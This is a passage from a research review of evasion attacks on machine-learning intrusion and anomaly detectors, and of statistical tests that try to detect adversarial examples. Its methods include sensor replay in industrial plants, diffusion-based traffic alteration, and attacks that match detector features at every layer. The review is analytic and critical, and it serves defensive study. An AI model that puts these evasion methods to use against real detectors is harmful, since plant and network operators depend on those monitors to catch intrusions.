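Only the support vector machine, a classifier that separates normal from abnormal readings, caught both the constant signal and the noise. To find out why, Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it on parts of its input. When it received readings from all three sensors at a single moment, a constant signal set to each sensor's median reduced detection to zero. When it received readings from one sensor at two moments, all the false signals evaded it. A version trained only on normal data remained resistant, so the resistance came from checking timing and the relations between sensors together, not from training on examples of attacks.

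These results have some limits because Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild the rule-mining and autoregressive detectors from published descriptions and ran them on data from a simulated water network. They also could not reproduce the rule-mining detector's original results on its original data. But they later extended the analysis to six detectors in *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (2022) and again found them generally vulnerable to signals of this kind.

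### Matching only some of the sensors

An attacker may control only some of a plant's sensors. Replayed readings from each of those sensors exactly match the marginal distribution of normal data, and their timing is genuine, but they may contradict readings from the sensors that the attacker can't change. When Erba and Tippenhauer replayed one of the support vector machine's three sensors, it flagged 96% of readings, compared with 77% when they replayed two and none when they replayed all three.

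*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) found a similar effect with an autoencoder. Replaying recorded readings for every sensor reduced the share of attack readings that the autoencoder flagged from 60% to 0% on simulated data with 43 variables, and from 68% to 7% on data from a real test plant with 82 sensors. On the simulated data, replaying only a chosen subset of variables raised more alarms than leaving the attack undisguised, unless the subset included at least 40 of the 43.

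Replaying only some of the sensors can reduce detection, although Erba and colleagues conclude that replay increases detection whenever an attacker controls less than 95% of the features. In their own results, replaying only the sensors connected to one controller reduced detection on the simulated data from 60% to 36%, and replaying three or more well-chosen sensors reduced it on the real plant. Whether a partial match helps the attacker seems to depend on how strongly the detector relies on relations between the replayed sensors and the rest.

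An attack designed around the detector needed to change far fewer sensors. Erba and colleagues searched for readings that reduced the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and cut detection on the real plant from 68% to 12% by changing only 4 of the 82 sensors. This required knowledge of the detector, but not reproducing the distribution of normal readings.

A detector may not check what its description suggests. The rule-mining detector's rules connect sensors, so it should have detected contradictions between them. Yet replaying only 4 of 43 variables reduced detection from 47% to about 1%.

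Evading one detector is also weak evidence that an attack will evade another that checks something else. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied a water-treatment plant monitored by a neural network and 23 fixed rules. One rule required an inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after a tank's level fell to 500 millimetres or below. Existing attacks on the neural network had limited success because they broke such rules. Jia and colleagues then designed an attack that accounted for both defences. It reduced the network's accuracy by about 50% on average and also evaded the rules.

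### NetDiffuser

Attacks now often use generative models to match normal data. Kumar and colleagues built NetDiffuser around a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. NetDiffuser adds adversarial changes between these steps, so that later steps can make the altered flow more realistic. It chooses the changes with a standard attack, either FGSM, which takes a single step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, or PGD or ACG, which take many steps.

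Kumar and colleagues tested NetDiffuser on three public data sets, CICIDS2017, CICDDoS2019 and UNSW-NB15, against four neural networks trained on labelled normal and malicious flows. They also tested whether separate monitors could recognise the altered flows as adversarial. One monitor, MANDA, filters traffic before it reaches the intrusion detector. Its ROC-AUC (AUC below) measures how well it separates adversarial flows from clean ones; random guessing scores 0.5.

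The table gives the results on UNSW-NB15 for a network with one hidden layer, which classified 89.12% of flows correctly before the attacks. "ND" marks the NetDiffuser versions.

| Attack | Wasserstein | Squared MMD | Accuracy after attack | MANDA AUC | Accuracy after filtering | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.1519 | 0.4904 | 16.43% | 0.918 | 62.23% | 30.18% |
| ND-FGSM | 0.0187 | 0.0043 | 65.71% | 0.758 | 46.84% | 47.45% |
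| PGD | 0.1106 | 0.4055 | 16.43% | 0.917 | 63.72% | 28.50% |
| ND-PGD | 0.0170 | 0.0041 | 67.48% | 0.758 | 48.32% | 45.78% |
| ACG | 0.1179 | 0.2852 | 31.35% | 0.904 | 59.04% | 33.75% |
| ND-ACG | 0.0141 | 0.0075 | 71.01% | 0.720 | 46.62% | 47.68% |

NetDiffuser's flows are much closer to the original data than plain FGSM's and harder for MANDA to recognise, but they fool the intrusion detector less often. Plain FGSM reduced the detector's accuracy by 73 percentage points, and NetDiffuser's version reduced it by 23. Kumar and colleagues argue that a moderate fall is an advantage because a sharp one would attract attention, but an operator cannot observe accuracy without knowing which flows are malicious. If more attacks evade the detector, the operator sees fewer alarms.

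The accuracy figures don't show how many attacks evaded the detector, because NetDiffuser alters both malicious and harmless flows. A fall in accuracy therefore includes both missed attacks and false alarms caused by the changes to harmless flows.

The success rate depends heavily on the filter. Kumar and colleagues define it as the loss of accuracy after MANDA has filtered the traffic, divided by the accuracy before the attack. Without the filter, the same formula gives 82% for plain FGSM and 26% for NetDiffuser's version, the opposite of their order with the filter.

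The paper's headline result, a success rate up to 29.93 percentage points higher than an ordinary attack's, shows the problem most clearly. It comes from testing a network with five hidden layers on CICDDoS2019. Before MANDA filtered the traffic, NetDiffuser reduced the network's accuracy only from 99.82% to 97.39%, so it caused few additional errors. After filtering, accuracy fell to 64.37%, which produced a reported success rate of 35.51%.

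A filter could cause such a fall by discarding correctly classified flows. If the final accuracy covers only the remaining flows, MANDA must have discarded at least 95% of the correctly classified ones. Alternatively, the calculation may count discarded flows as errors, or the two accuracies may cover different sets of flows. In each case, most of the reported success comes from filtering rather than from altered flows that deceived the intrusion detector.

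The reference set consists of the original flows, both normal and malicious. The small distances therefore show only that the altered collection resembles the mixed collection it came from, whereas the argument for evasion requires altered attacks to resemble normal traffic. An altered attack that stayed close to other attacks would also keep the distances small.

Kumar and colleagues say that scores close to the baseline would confirm that the flows are "effectively drawn from the same statistical distribution as real traffic". But they don't report a clean baseline (the distance between two clean samples) or a significance test, and they don't give the kernel or bandwidth for MMD. The table supports the claim that NetDiffuser's flows are closer to the originals than those of the ordinary attacks, but it cannot show that they are close enough to count as a match.

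MANDA's results show that NetDiffuser's flows are distributed differently from clean ones. If two distributions have a total variation distance of δ, no monitor that scores one flow at a time can have an AUC above 1 − (1 − δ)²/2. MANDA's AUC of 0.758 therefore requires a distance of at least 0.30 between NetDiffuser's flows and clean ones, even though the squared MMD is only 0.0043.

NetDiffuser also changes the features of a flow, such as its shortest packet length, without producing real packets that have them. Kumar and colleagues concede that changing the shortest packet length can affect the average, but argue that the dependence is weak enough for their purposes.

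In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did alter real packets. Their system, NetMasquerade, imitates the packet sizes and delays of normal traffic, the kind of information that its target detectors use. They report a success rate of over 96.65% against six detectors in 80 scenarios. But NetMasquerade also learns from whether the detector blocks its traffic, so the result doesn't show how well imitating normal traffic would work without that feedback. They also report a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only 0.013, but it compares the bandwidth of the altered and original attacks, so it is evidence that the attack's rate changed little, not that the traffic looked normal.

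### Which detector does a match help to evade?

In the NetDiffuser study, distance from the original data was more closely related to evading MANDA than to evading the intrusion detector. Kumar and colleagues list MMD, MANDA's AUC and the intrusion detector's loss of accuracy for 18 NetDiffuser attacks, covering three attack methods, two networks and three data sets. Across these attacks, the rank correlation between MMD and MANDA's AUC is 0.80, so flows closer to the original data were generally harder for MANDA to recognise. The rank correlation between MMD and the intrusion detector's loss of accuracy is −0.06, which is practically no relationship.

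The correlation with MANDA's AUC is only a rough guide, because MMD values from data sets with different features aren't strictly comparable. The relationship holds within UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017 but disappears within CICDDoS2019. In one experiment there, NetDiffuser reduced the squared MMD of FGSM from 0.4844 to 0.1266, yet MANDA's AUC stayed almost perfect, at 0.9976 before and 0.9988 after.

The difference between the two correlations makes sense because the intrusion detector and MANDA detect different things. The intrusion detector classifies each flow as normal or malicious. Moving a malicious flow closer to the original data doesn't necessarily move it into the region the detector classifies as normal. MANDA is designed to separate altered flows from unaltered ones. Its clean examples include malicious flows, so its reference set is much like the one Kumar and colleagues used to calculate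 their distances.

Even so, *MANDA*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, uses two checks that don't measure distance between distributions. The first compares the intrusion detector's label for a flow with the class of similar flows in the training data. The second tests whether adding a little random noise changes the detector's label. A flow can look natural because it lies among ordinary malicious flows, while the detector labels it normal. MANDA can flag that contradiction, but a distance computed from the features alone cannot show it.

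Wang and colleagues assume that an altered attack must stay close to other attacks to remain malicious. They argue that if it moved fully into the normal region, it would become a normal sample with no harmful effect. This is true only if the features capture what makes the attack harmful. PAYL used byte frequencies, which did not capture this, so a packet could carry attack code and still look normal.

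Kumar and colleagues also tested a monitor called Artifact, which checks whether a flow lies in a sparsely populated region of the intrusion detector's internal features and how uncertain the detector's prediction is. On UNSW-NB15 with the one-layer network, Artifact's AUC fell from 0.9985 for plain FGSM to 0.5021 for NetDiffuser's version, which is no better than guessing. MANDA's AUC on the same attack was still 0.758, so a researcher who had tested only Artifact could have wrongly concluded that the altered flows were undetectable.

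## Can a statistical test tell adversarial examples from ordinary data?

MANDA and Artifact judge one flow at a time. Other defences collect a batch of inputs, run a two-sample test against clean data, and treat a rejection as a sign of attack. Attack researchers want their samples to pass these same tests, so the research on defences also shows which adversarial samples pass and why. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, not anomaly detectors. It began in 2017 with a claim that the tests easily detect adversarial examples, and later studies have repeatedly overturned earlier ones.

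### Detection with 10 to 100 inputs

Grosse and colleagues compared clean and adversarial data from three datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, DREBIN describes harmless and malicious Android apps by yes/no features, and MicroRNA contains medical data with five measurements per sample. They created the adversarial data with four attacks. FGSM, the one-step attack that NetDiffuser also used, shifts every feature, while JSMA changes a few influential ones. The SVM attack moves an input across the boundary of a linear classifier, and the decision-tree attack changes the one or two features that send an input down a different branch.

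Grosse and colleagues used an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel at the 5% level. They repeated each comparison 200 times and counted an attack as confidently detected only if the test rejected the hypothesis of equal distributions every time. The table gives the smallest batch that met this standard. Clean data passed the test about 95% of the time, as expected at the 5% level.

| Data | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
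|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | not detected with 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | not run | 50 |

Some of the adversarial malware examples were too easy to detect. FGSM and the SVM attack gave DREBIN's yes/no features fractional values, which a simple format check would also have caught.

The attack that escaped detection on MNIST changed an average of one pixel out of 784. The MMD between these digits and the training data was 0.100, slightly less than the 0.105 for unaltered digits. Grosse and colleagues also measured harmless changes. Mirrored digits had an MMD of 0.306, and blurred ones had 1.021, more than any of the attacks. A rejection therefore shows that a batch differs from the reference set, but not that anyone has attacked it. MMD and energy distance sometimes disagreed. Reducing the detail in the images raised MMD to 2.159 but lowered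 energy distance from 130.85 to 102.7.

The result also depended on the reference set. Grosse and colleagues repeated the test one class at a time, comparing altered digits with either their original class or the class the model wrongly assigned. According to their results table, 50 digits from the decision-tree attack were enough to detect it against the original class, but 500 were not enough against the assigned class. They state the opposite in the text. In either case, the test detected the altered digits against only one of the two classes.

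### The same test on a car's network

Aliyu, van Engelenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Detection of Adversarial examples in Blockchain-based Federated Forest Invehicle Network Intrusion*, applied this test and the same four attacks to an intrusion detector. Their data, from the internal network of a Kia Soul, contained normal traffic and denial-of-service, fuzzy and impersonation attacks. The detector combined random forests trained on data from different vehicles. Aliyu and colleagues built the adversarial samples against other models and changed the features rather than the messages themselves.

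They tried batches of 50, 100, 500 and 1,000. The fourth column gives the smallest batch size that revealed the attack in denial-of-service, fuzzy, impersonation and normal traffic, in that order. A dash means that none of these sizes revealed it.

| Attack | MMD | Energy distance | Smallest batch | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0226 | 2.8654 | | about 0.98 |
| FGSM, strength 0.50 | 0.4027 | 4.1742 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | about 0.2 |
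| SVM attack | 0.2520 | 3.3947 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | about 0.2 |
| JSMA | 0.0185 | 2.8698 | 50, 500, –, 50 | no real loss |
| Decision-tree attack | 0.0599 | 2.8576 | 500, –, –, – | about 0.34 |

The results in the last two rows are the opposite of what a defender would want. JSMA did not reduce the detector's accuracy, yet the test detected it in three of the four classes. The decision-tree attack cut accuracy to about a third, but the test missed it in three of the four classes, even with 1,000 samples. By MMD, JSMA examples are closer to the reference data than clean samples are, while decision-tree examples are not. Energy distance gives the opposite result for both attacks.

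The distributions must have differed despite these passes. A fall in accuracy from 0.98 to 0.34 requires the total variation distance between original and altered samples to be at least 0.64, averaged over the classes. The test also failed to detect FGSM at strengths of 0.29 and below. Aliyu and colleagues conclude that the statistical approach is enough to detect adversarial attacks on their detector, but their results support this only for attacks that change the features a lot.

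### An attack that changes less

Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed within months, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, that the test's early success depended on crude attacks. Their attack searches for the smallest change that makes a classifier choose a particular wrong label. They kept Grosse and colleagues' approximation of MMD and the permutation test. The test did not distinguish 100 altered MNIST digits from ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it did not do so even with 10,000 altered images.

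Carlini and Wagner did nothing to evade the test, because the simulated attacker in this experiment did not know about it. The changes were too small to affect a kernel that compares pixels. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is at most √2 times the average distance the inputs move, divided by the bandwidth. The attack moved CIFAR images by an average of 0.169, so at a bandwidth of 10 the squared MMD could be at most about 0.0006. A batch of 10,000 uses every image in the CIFAR test set, so if the clean images came from the same set, the test compared altered images with their own originals, which makes a rejection even less likely.

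The two distributions were nevertheless far apart. The classifier had labelled 91.5% of the clean test images correctly, and by construction it mislabelled the altered ones. A person can still read the right label from an altered image, so whether the classifier is wrong depends on the image alone. The total variation distance is at least the difference between the two error rates, so it must be about 0.9 or more.

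Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples "without significant modification". They warned against trusting a difference before understanding its cause. Another defence had separated adversarial from clean MNIST digits by their less important principal components, which are combinations of pixels that vary little across the data. The difference came from border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in clean MNIST digits but not in adversarial ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR, which has no such border.

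### A better representation

Gao and colleagues reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 and traced it to three causes. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels measures image similarity poorly, and earlier researchers had not chosen the bandwidth to maximise the test's power or accounted for the dependence between adversarial samples.

The replacement test, SAMMD, compares images mainly by their semantic features, which are the numbers in the classifier's second-to-last layer. These numbers summarise what the classifier has detected in the image, so a change that is negligible in the pixels can be large in these features. SAMMD tunes its kernel on one half of the data and runs the test on the other half.

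To deal with dependence in the data, Gao and colleagues replaced shuffling with a "wild bootstrap", which multiplies the terms of the statistic by correlated random numbers so that the simulated values keep some of that dependence. They introduced dependence in two ways, by attacking images the classifier had been trained on and by making four altered images from each original. In both cases, an ordinary MMD test with an optimised bandwidth rejected true matches more than 5% of the time, and the wild bootstrap corrected this.

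In batches of 500, SAMMD had the highest detection rate of all the valid tests against each of six attacks. It also worked when its features came from a classifier other than the one under attack. Gao and colleagues excluded two rival tests, which used other features designed to reveal adversarial examples, because they rejected clean images far more than 5% of the time. A test that rejects too many clean images can have a high detection rate even if it can't tell them from adversarial ones.

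Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples had therefore passed only a test that compared pixels using one kernel. Comparing the detector's own scores works for a similar reason, since both methods use a form of the data that reflects what the model responds to.

### Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

Instead of choosing a kernel, a researcher can train a classifier and let it find the difference. The classifier two-sample test has three steps:

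1. Label the reference samples 0 and the adversarial samples 1, and split the mixture into a training part and a held-out part, with equal numbers of each label.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
3. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part, and reject the null hypothesis if the accuracy is too far above 50% to be chance.

If adversarial examples and ordinary data come from the same distribution, the labels are arbitrary and no classifier can expect to beat 50% accuracy at telling them apart. With n held-out samples, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, so a test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same when accuracy exceeds roughly 0.5 + 0.82/√n. This threshold is 58% with 100 samples, 55% with 300 and 51% with 10,000.

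A classifier's accuracy also puts a lower limit on the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, so if a classifier's true accuracy is 75%, TV must be at least 0.5. An accuracy near 50% puts no upper limit on TV, because a better classifier might have told the samples apart, as the random forest did on Zarkadis and Douligeris's synthetic traffic.

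The reference samples should come from different originals than the adversarial examples. Otherwise, the split can put an original in the training part and its altered copy in the held-out part. A nearest-neighbour classifier will then label the altered copy clean, because the closest training sample is its original. This can push accuracy below 50% even if the sets differ.

### Matching natural data at every layer

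Gao and colleagues tried to defeat their own test, SAMMD, and failed. They argued that an attacker could not target its kernel because the test learns a new one from each batch. When they attacked a version with fixed settings, SAMMD still detected the samples, and only 61.34% of them fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack.

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, overturned that result. Their attack builds a batch of samples together. It minimises a weighted sum of the classifier's error on the attacker's chosen labels and the MMD between the batch's features and those of natural images. Against a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, SAMMD had detected three ordinary attacks every time with 50 samples or fewer. When the new attack matched the features of the second-to-last layer, SAMMD detected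 1% of batches of 100, and nearly all the samples still fooled the classifier.

The samples matched natural images only at the layers the attack targeted and some similar ones. MMD tests still detected 80% to 100% of the batches at most of the earlier layers. In another trial, matching the 5th layer reduced detection there to 3% but left it at 100% at the 14th. Kaya and colleagues then matched all the layers at once, and detection with 100 samples fell to 0% to 3% at every layer.

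This came at a cost, which depended on the weight given to MMD:

| Weight on MMD | Samples that fooled the classifier | Batches of 300 that SAMMD detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

Detection of 6% is close to the 5% expected for clean data, so at a weight of 32 the attacker gives up very little.

Larger batches showed that the match was still incomplete. With 1,000 samples to tune the kernel and another 1,000 to test, SAMMD detected 78% of batches, with a false alarm rate of 4%. Tests at single layers, which need no tuning samples, detected at most 27% with 1,000 samples. Kaya and colleagues doubt that a real defender would have so many adversarial samples, but a researcher validating an attack can generate as many as needed.

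Changing the test statistic affected detection less than changing the network that supplied the features. A classifier two-sample test, with 300 samples for training and 300 for testing, detected at most 6% of batches at any layer, compared with 7% for MMD. But when Kaya and colleagues tested the same adversarial samples using features from a second network of the same design, detection at the best layer rose from 3% to 84% with 100 samples per batch. With 50 samples, it was only 19%.

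Testing samples in batches can also detect adversarial examples that look natural individually. An older attack moves each altered image's features close to those of one randomly chosen natural image, and it evades detectors that inspect single images. When Kaya and colleagues tested its samples in batches of 100, they detected over 60% at most of the network's layers.

One experiment, which involved no classification error, used photographs of Boeing 747s altered until their features matched those of Boeing 737s. Before the alteration, a classifier two-sample test separated the two aircraft every time with 100 photographs of each, but afterwards it never did, even with 300. The altered photographs still showed 747s, so the two sets still differed in the respect that mattered, the type of aircraft, even though their features matched.

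### Testing for spread and instability

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) return to defence in *USAD*, arguing that MMD mainly responds to a shift in the centre of the data, whereas adversarial examples often differ in the spread of their features and in how strongly those features react to noise. USAD measures each of these properties separately.

The first statistic, variance discrepancy, compares spread. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a sample is 1 minus the average similarity between its members, and the statistic is the squared difference between the two samples' spreads:

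VD = (mean k(X, X′) − mean k(Y, Y′))²

Both averages also appear in the formula for MMD. With the same kernel, the true VD is at most four times the true squared MMD, so any difference that VD can detect also shows up in the true MMD. VD can reveal some of these differences with far fewer samples, but it misses a pure shift, in which all the features move but stay as spread out as before.

The second statistic, which Zhou and colleagues call perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), adds random noise to each input several times and records how the features vary in response. It then uses MMD to compare these patterns of variation between the two samples. USAD combines both statistics, giving less weight to information they share.

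The table shows the percentage of batches that each test detected on CIFAR-10. The attack could change each colour value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. MMD-DUAL, a 2025 method, learns and combines several kernels. The adaptive attack was designed to fool the classifier and reduce the tested statistic at the same time.

| Test | Ordinary attack, 10 samples | Ordinary attack, 50 samples | Adaptive attack, 10 samples | Adaptive attack, 50 samples |
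|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29% | 83% | not listed | not listed |
| MMD-DUAL | 75% | 100% | not listed | not listed |
| VD | 100% | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| PCD | 49% | 100% | 39% | 91% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |

An attack researcher who tested ten samples with SAMMD could report a pass about 70% of the time, while VD would reject the same samples every time. But VD loses most of its power when the attack targets it. USAD withstands targeted attacks much better, probably because it is hard to suppress both signals at once.

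That robustness is provisional. The table omits how many adaptive samples still fooled the classifier, and Kaya and colleagues' results show that an attacker can trade success at fooling the classifier for a lower chance of detection. An adaptive attack may also fail because it was poorly designed. When Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade a defence based on the classifier's uncertainty, it still detected 60% of their samples. They found that the function they were minimising was unsuitable, and they defeated the defence with a different one.

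Zhou and colleagues also mixed clean images into batches of 50. USAD detected 90% of batches when 40% of the images were adversarial, and 35% when 20% were. SAMMD detected only 5% of batches at the 20% level, the same as its expected rate of false alarms. An attack researcher's batch is therefore more likely to pass the test if it includes many unaltered or barely altered samples.

Like the earlier tests, USAD is not specific to attacks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless change in the data that affects the same properties can trigger it, and that the clean reference set has to represent the data the system will process.

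### Optimising against the test

A statistical test is informative about adversarial samples only if the samples could have failed it. If the attack minimised the test statistic, a low value mainly shows that the minimisation worked.

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) evaded a test that checks images one at a time. The test adds noise to an image and measures whether the classifier's scores shift towards another class, as they tend to do for ordinary adversarial examples. With enough noise, it caught over 96% of these at a false positive rate of 1%. The researchers then built samples whose scores, with and without noise, imitated the average scores of clean images. The test caught at most 2.2% of these samples, even with the false positive rate set at 5%, so it flagged them less often than clean images.

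Yet a new classifier trained on the altered images' scores still caught 62.7% of them at a 5% false positive rate, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.57 between their scores and those of clean images. When Hosseini and colleagues also targeted this classifier, its detection rate fell to 1.7%. Each successful evasion shows only that the attack could evade the detector it targeted.

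Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, used the test in both the attack and its evaluation. They studied time series, such as sensor readings, using six data sets and four kinds of neural network. They first trained a discriminator, a second network that separates altered from unaltered series, and gradually weakened the attack during training so that the discriminator would learn to recognise small changes. They then designed the final attack to fool both the original classifier and the discriminator.

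They scored efficiency as 1 minus the classifier's F1 score on altered data, and concealability as 1 minus the discriminator's F1 score. (F1 combines the share of positives found with the share of alarms that are correct.)

| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| Older attack with smoother changes | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| With discriminator, harmonic combination | 0.819 | 0.800 |
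| With discriminator, simple sum | 0.744 | 0.878 |

Concealability rises steeply for a modest loss of efficiency, but Sokerin and colleagues measured concealability with the same discriminator that they optimized the attack to evade. They trained that discriminator only on ordinary attacks, not on concealed ones. They also reported the best result from many attack settings, chosen by a measure that includes concealability.

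The score suggests that the concealed series can still be distinguished from real ones. On a balanced set, a discriminator that guessed at random would have an F1 of about 0.5, and so a concealability of about 0.5. A value of 0.878 means that the discriminator wrongly accepts almost all the altered series. This is consistent with the series having moved into a region that this discriminator scores as especially normal, and a new discriminator might learn to recognise that region. Training one on the finished samples and scoring it on held-out ones would turn the experiment into a classifier two-sample test.

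Acharya and Zhang avoid part of this problem in their malware study by applying penalties to the malware's features and measuring drift from the classifier's outputs. This separation allowed them to detect an MMD penalty that increased drift.

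## Does statistical similarity show that an attack still does harm?

An altered attack that evades the detector is useless to an attacker if it no longer works. Because their denial-of-service variants resembled the original attacks, Sabeel and colleagues inferred that the variants still worked. Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, built a similar assumption into their attack. They trained a generator against a discriminator that learns to distinguish altered attacks from real ones, and expected the resulting resemblance to help keep the altered flows within the rules of network traffic.

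Randhawa, Aslam and colleagues (2022) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Evasion Generative Adversarial Network for Botnet Detection* that a generator that follows the distribution of real attacks may well produce samples that don't work as attacks. They consider an attack's functionality preserved only if it can still do the harm it was originally designed to do.

### What a match leaves out

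A distribution describes how often certain feature values occur, so it doesn't show whether a particular attack harms a particular target. If someone replaces the attack code in every packet with random bytes of the same length, the packet lengths, counts and timing stay the same. Every distance computed from those features is then zero, even though the attacks no longer work.

A change in the target can also make an attack harmless. Suppose a server is under a Slowloris attack whose flows have gaps of 20 to 30 seconds. If the administrator shortens the server's time limit from 30 seconds to 15, those flows no longer hold their connections open, although their distribution is the same.

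If the features do determine whether an attack works, total variation distance limits how far the share of working attacks can fall, just as it limits the change in the alarm rate. But the limit is too loose to help when an attack evades well. Suppose all the original attacks work and the alteration cuts the detection rate from 95% to 20%. The total variation distance is then at least 0.75, so as few as 25% of the altered attacks may still work. These could be the 20% that the detector still catches plus another 5% that evade it. Since 5% of the original attacks already evaded the detector, the bound doesn't guarantee any increase in attacks that both work and evade. The same is true at other detection rates, because the distance is always at least as large as the gain in evasion.

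### Valid flows that are no longer attacks

Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, also require a realistic sample to be valid (it obeys the rules of its domain) and coherent (it still serves the purpose of its class of attack). In their Slowloris example, the 26–24 flow is invalid, and the 18–32 flow is valid but incoherent.

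Coherence also affects how researchers should count successes. A fast denial-of-service attack overloads a server with requests, so its packets arrive close together. Lengthening the gaps between packets may make a detector label the flow benign, but the flow may then be too slow to overload the server. Vitorino and colleagues point out that the detector's label would then be correct. An attack success rate that counts every benign label as a success therefore includes some correct decisions by the detector.

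To prevent this, they require that the shortest gap in such a flow not exceed the highest value known for that class of attack. The rule is easy to check, but it compares the flow with recorded attacks and doesn't measure the effect on a server. It could reject a slower flood that would still overload a weak server.

As with the shuffled columns, breaking a rule that connects two features can leave both features' distributions unchanged. Suppose half the flows in a collection have a shortest gap of 1 second and a longest gap of 5 seconds, and the other half have a shortest gap of 20 seconds and a longest gap of 30. If the two halves swap their longest gaps, the second half has a longest gap of 5 seconds and a shortest gap of 20, which is impossible. Each feature still has the same values across the whole collection.

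### The closest match broke the most rules

*Flow-based Network Traffic Generation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) shows the same problem on a large scale. It compared several synthetic traffic generators trained on about 22 million flows from a simulated company network. The simplest generator drew each attribute independently from its distribution in the training data. The best of the others, E-WGAN-GP, was a generative adversarial network that learned relations between attributes.

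The paper also included real traffic from another week on the same network. Each distance in the table is the straight-line distance between an attribute's distribution in the training data and its distribution in the data under test. The percentages appear to be shares of the flows to which each rule applies.

| Check | Independent draws | E-WGAN-GP | Real traffic, another week |
|---|---|---|---|
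| Distance, bytes | 0.0002 | 0.0278 | 0.0452 |
| Distance, TCP flags | 0.0003 | 0.0082 | 0.0687 |
| UDP flows have no TCP flags | 14.08% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Name lookups (DNS) use UDP | 15.08% | 99.84% | 100% |
| Byte count is possible for the packet count | 71.26% | 99.49% | 100% |
| NetBIOS messages stay inside the network | 0.07% | 92.57% | 100% |

The independent draws were the closest match on all nine measured attributes, and the real traffic was more than 100 times as far away on each. Ranking the data sets by these distances would have put the independent draws ahead of real traffic, even though the real traffic obeyed every rule and most of the independently drawn UDP flows carried flags that belong to a different protocol. According to the paper, exact reproduction isn't desirable anyway, because real traffic changes from week to week.

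Learning the joint distribution helps, as E-WGAN-GP's results show, but it doesn't guarantee valid traffic. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2025) report in *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* that leading generators still produce UDP packets with TCP flags. One system, NetDiffusion, tries to correct its output after generating it but still mishandles the exchange that opens a TCP connection. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Network Traffic Synthesis* (2025), more than 80% of the work in its field doesn't consider whether the traffic follows protocol standards.

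Kumar and colleagues support the claim that NetDiffuser's flows are realistic by showing that they preserve correlations between features better than plain PGD's flows do. Preserving correlations should make impossible combinations of feature values less common, but it is not evidence that any particular flow still does harm.

### Enforcing the rules on adversarial samples

*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* measured how many adversarial samples break the rules. It ran seven standard attack methods on malicious flows from NSL-KDD, an older public data set with 41 features per connection, then filtered the results. The filter rounded yes/no features to 0 or 1, then checked that each flow used only one protocol and had a service and flags that belong to it.

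In attacks on a simple neural network, up to 80.3% of the samples were invalid, and Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the lowest share of invalid samples. The paper describes JSMA as the most practical method because it changes only a few features, and PGD, FGSM and BIM (a repeated version of FGSM) as less suitable because they tend to change every feature. Against a convolutional network, PGD, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool produced no valid samples.

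Enforcing the rules reduced the attacks' "severity" by 52.49% to 99.84% for most methods. Severity means the effect on the classifier, not harm to a computer or network. These figures may be in percentage points, since the paper elsewhere describes differences in points as percentages. The paper also tested the samples made against the simple network on other classifiers. Each cell gives the severity before and after filtering.

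| Classifier | JSMA | Carlini and Wagner | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.32 → 25.55 | 35.84 → 25.55 | 36.09 → 1.61 | 53.80 → 1.70 |
| Random forest | 41.61 → 4.27 | 39.20 → 31.39 | 42.11 → 4.18 | 48.03 → 4.27 |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.39 → 44.13 | 35.29 → 25.75 | 35.77 → 0.76 | 38.42 → 0.85 |
| Convolutional network | 23.83 → 9.98 | 8.53 → 1.92 | 23.19 → 0.07 | 54.38 → 0.16 |

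FGSM and PGD lost nearly all their effect after filtering removed flows that could not exist, so most of their apparent success depended on those flows. JSMA's severity against the nearest-neighbour classifier rose after filtering. This could not happen if severity were still measured against the original number of samples, so the later figure is probably a share of the samples that remained.

As printed, the filter keeps only TCP flows, so it would count any valid UDP attack as invalid. It could also accept invalid attacks, because it doesn't check whether a flow can still do harm or check relations between quantities such as bytes and packets, although the paper discusses those relations.

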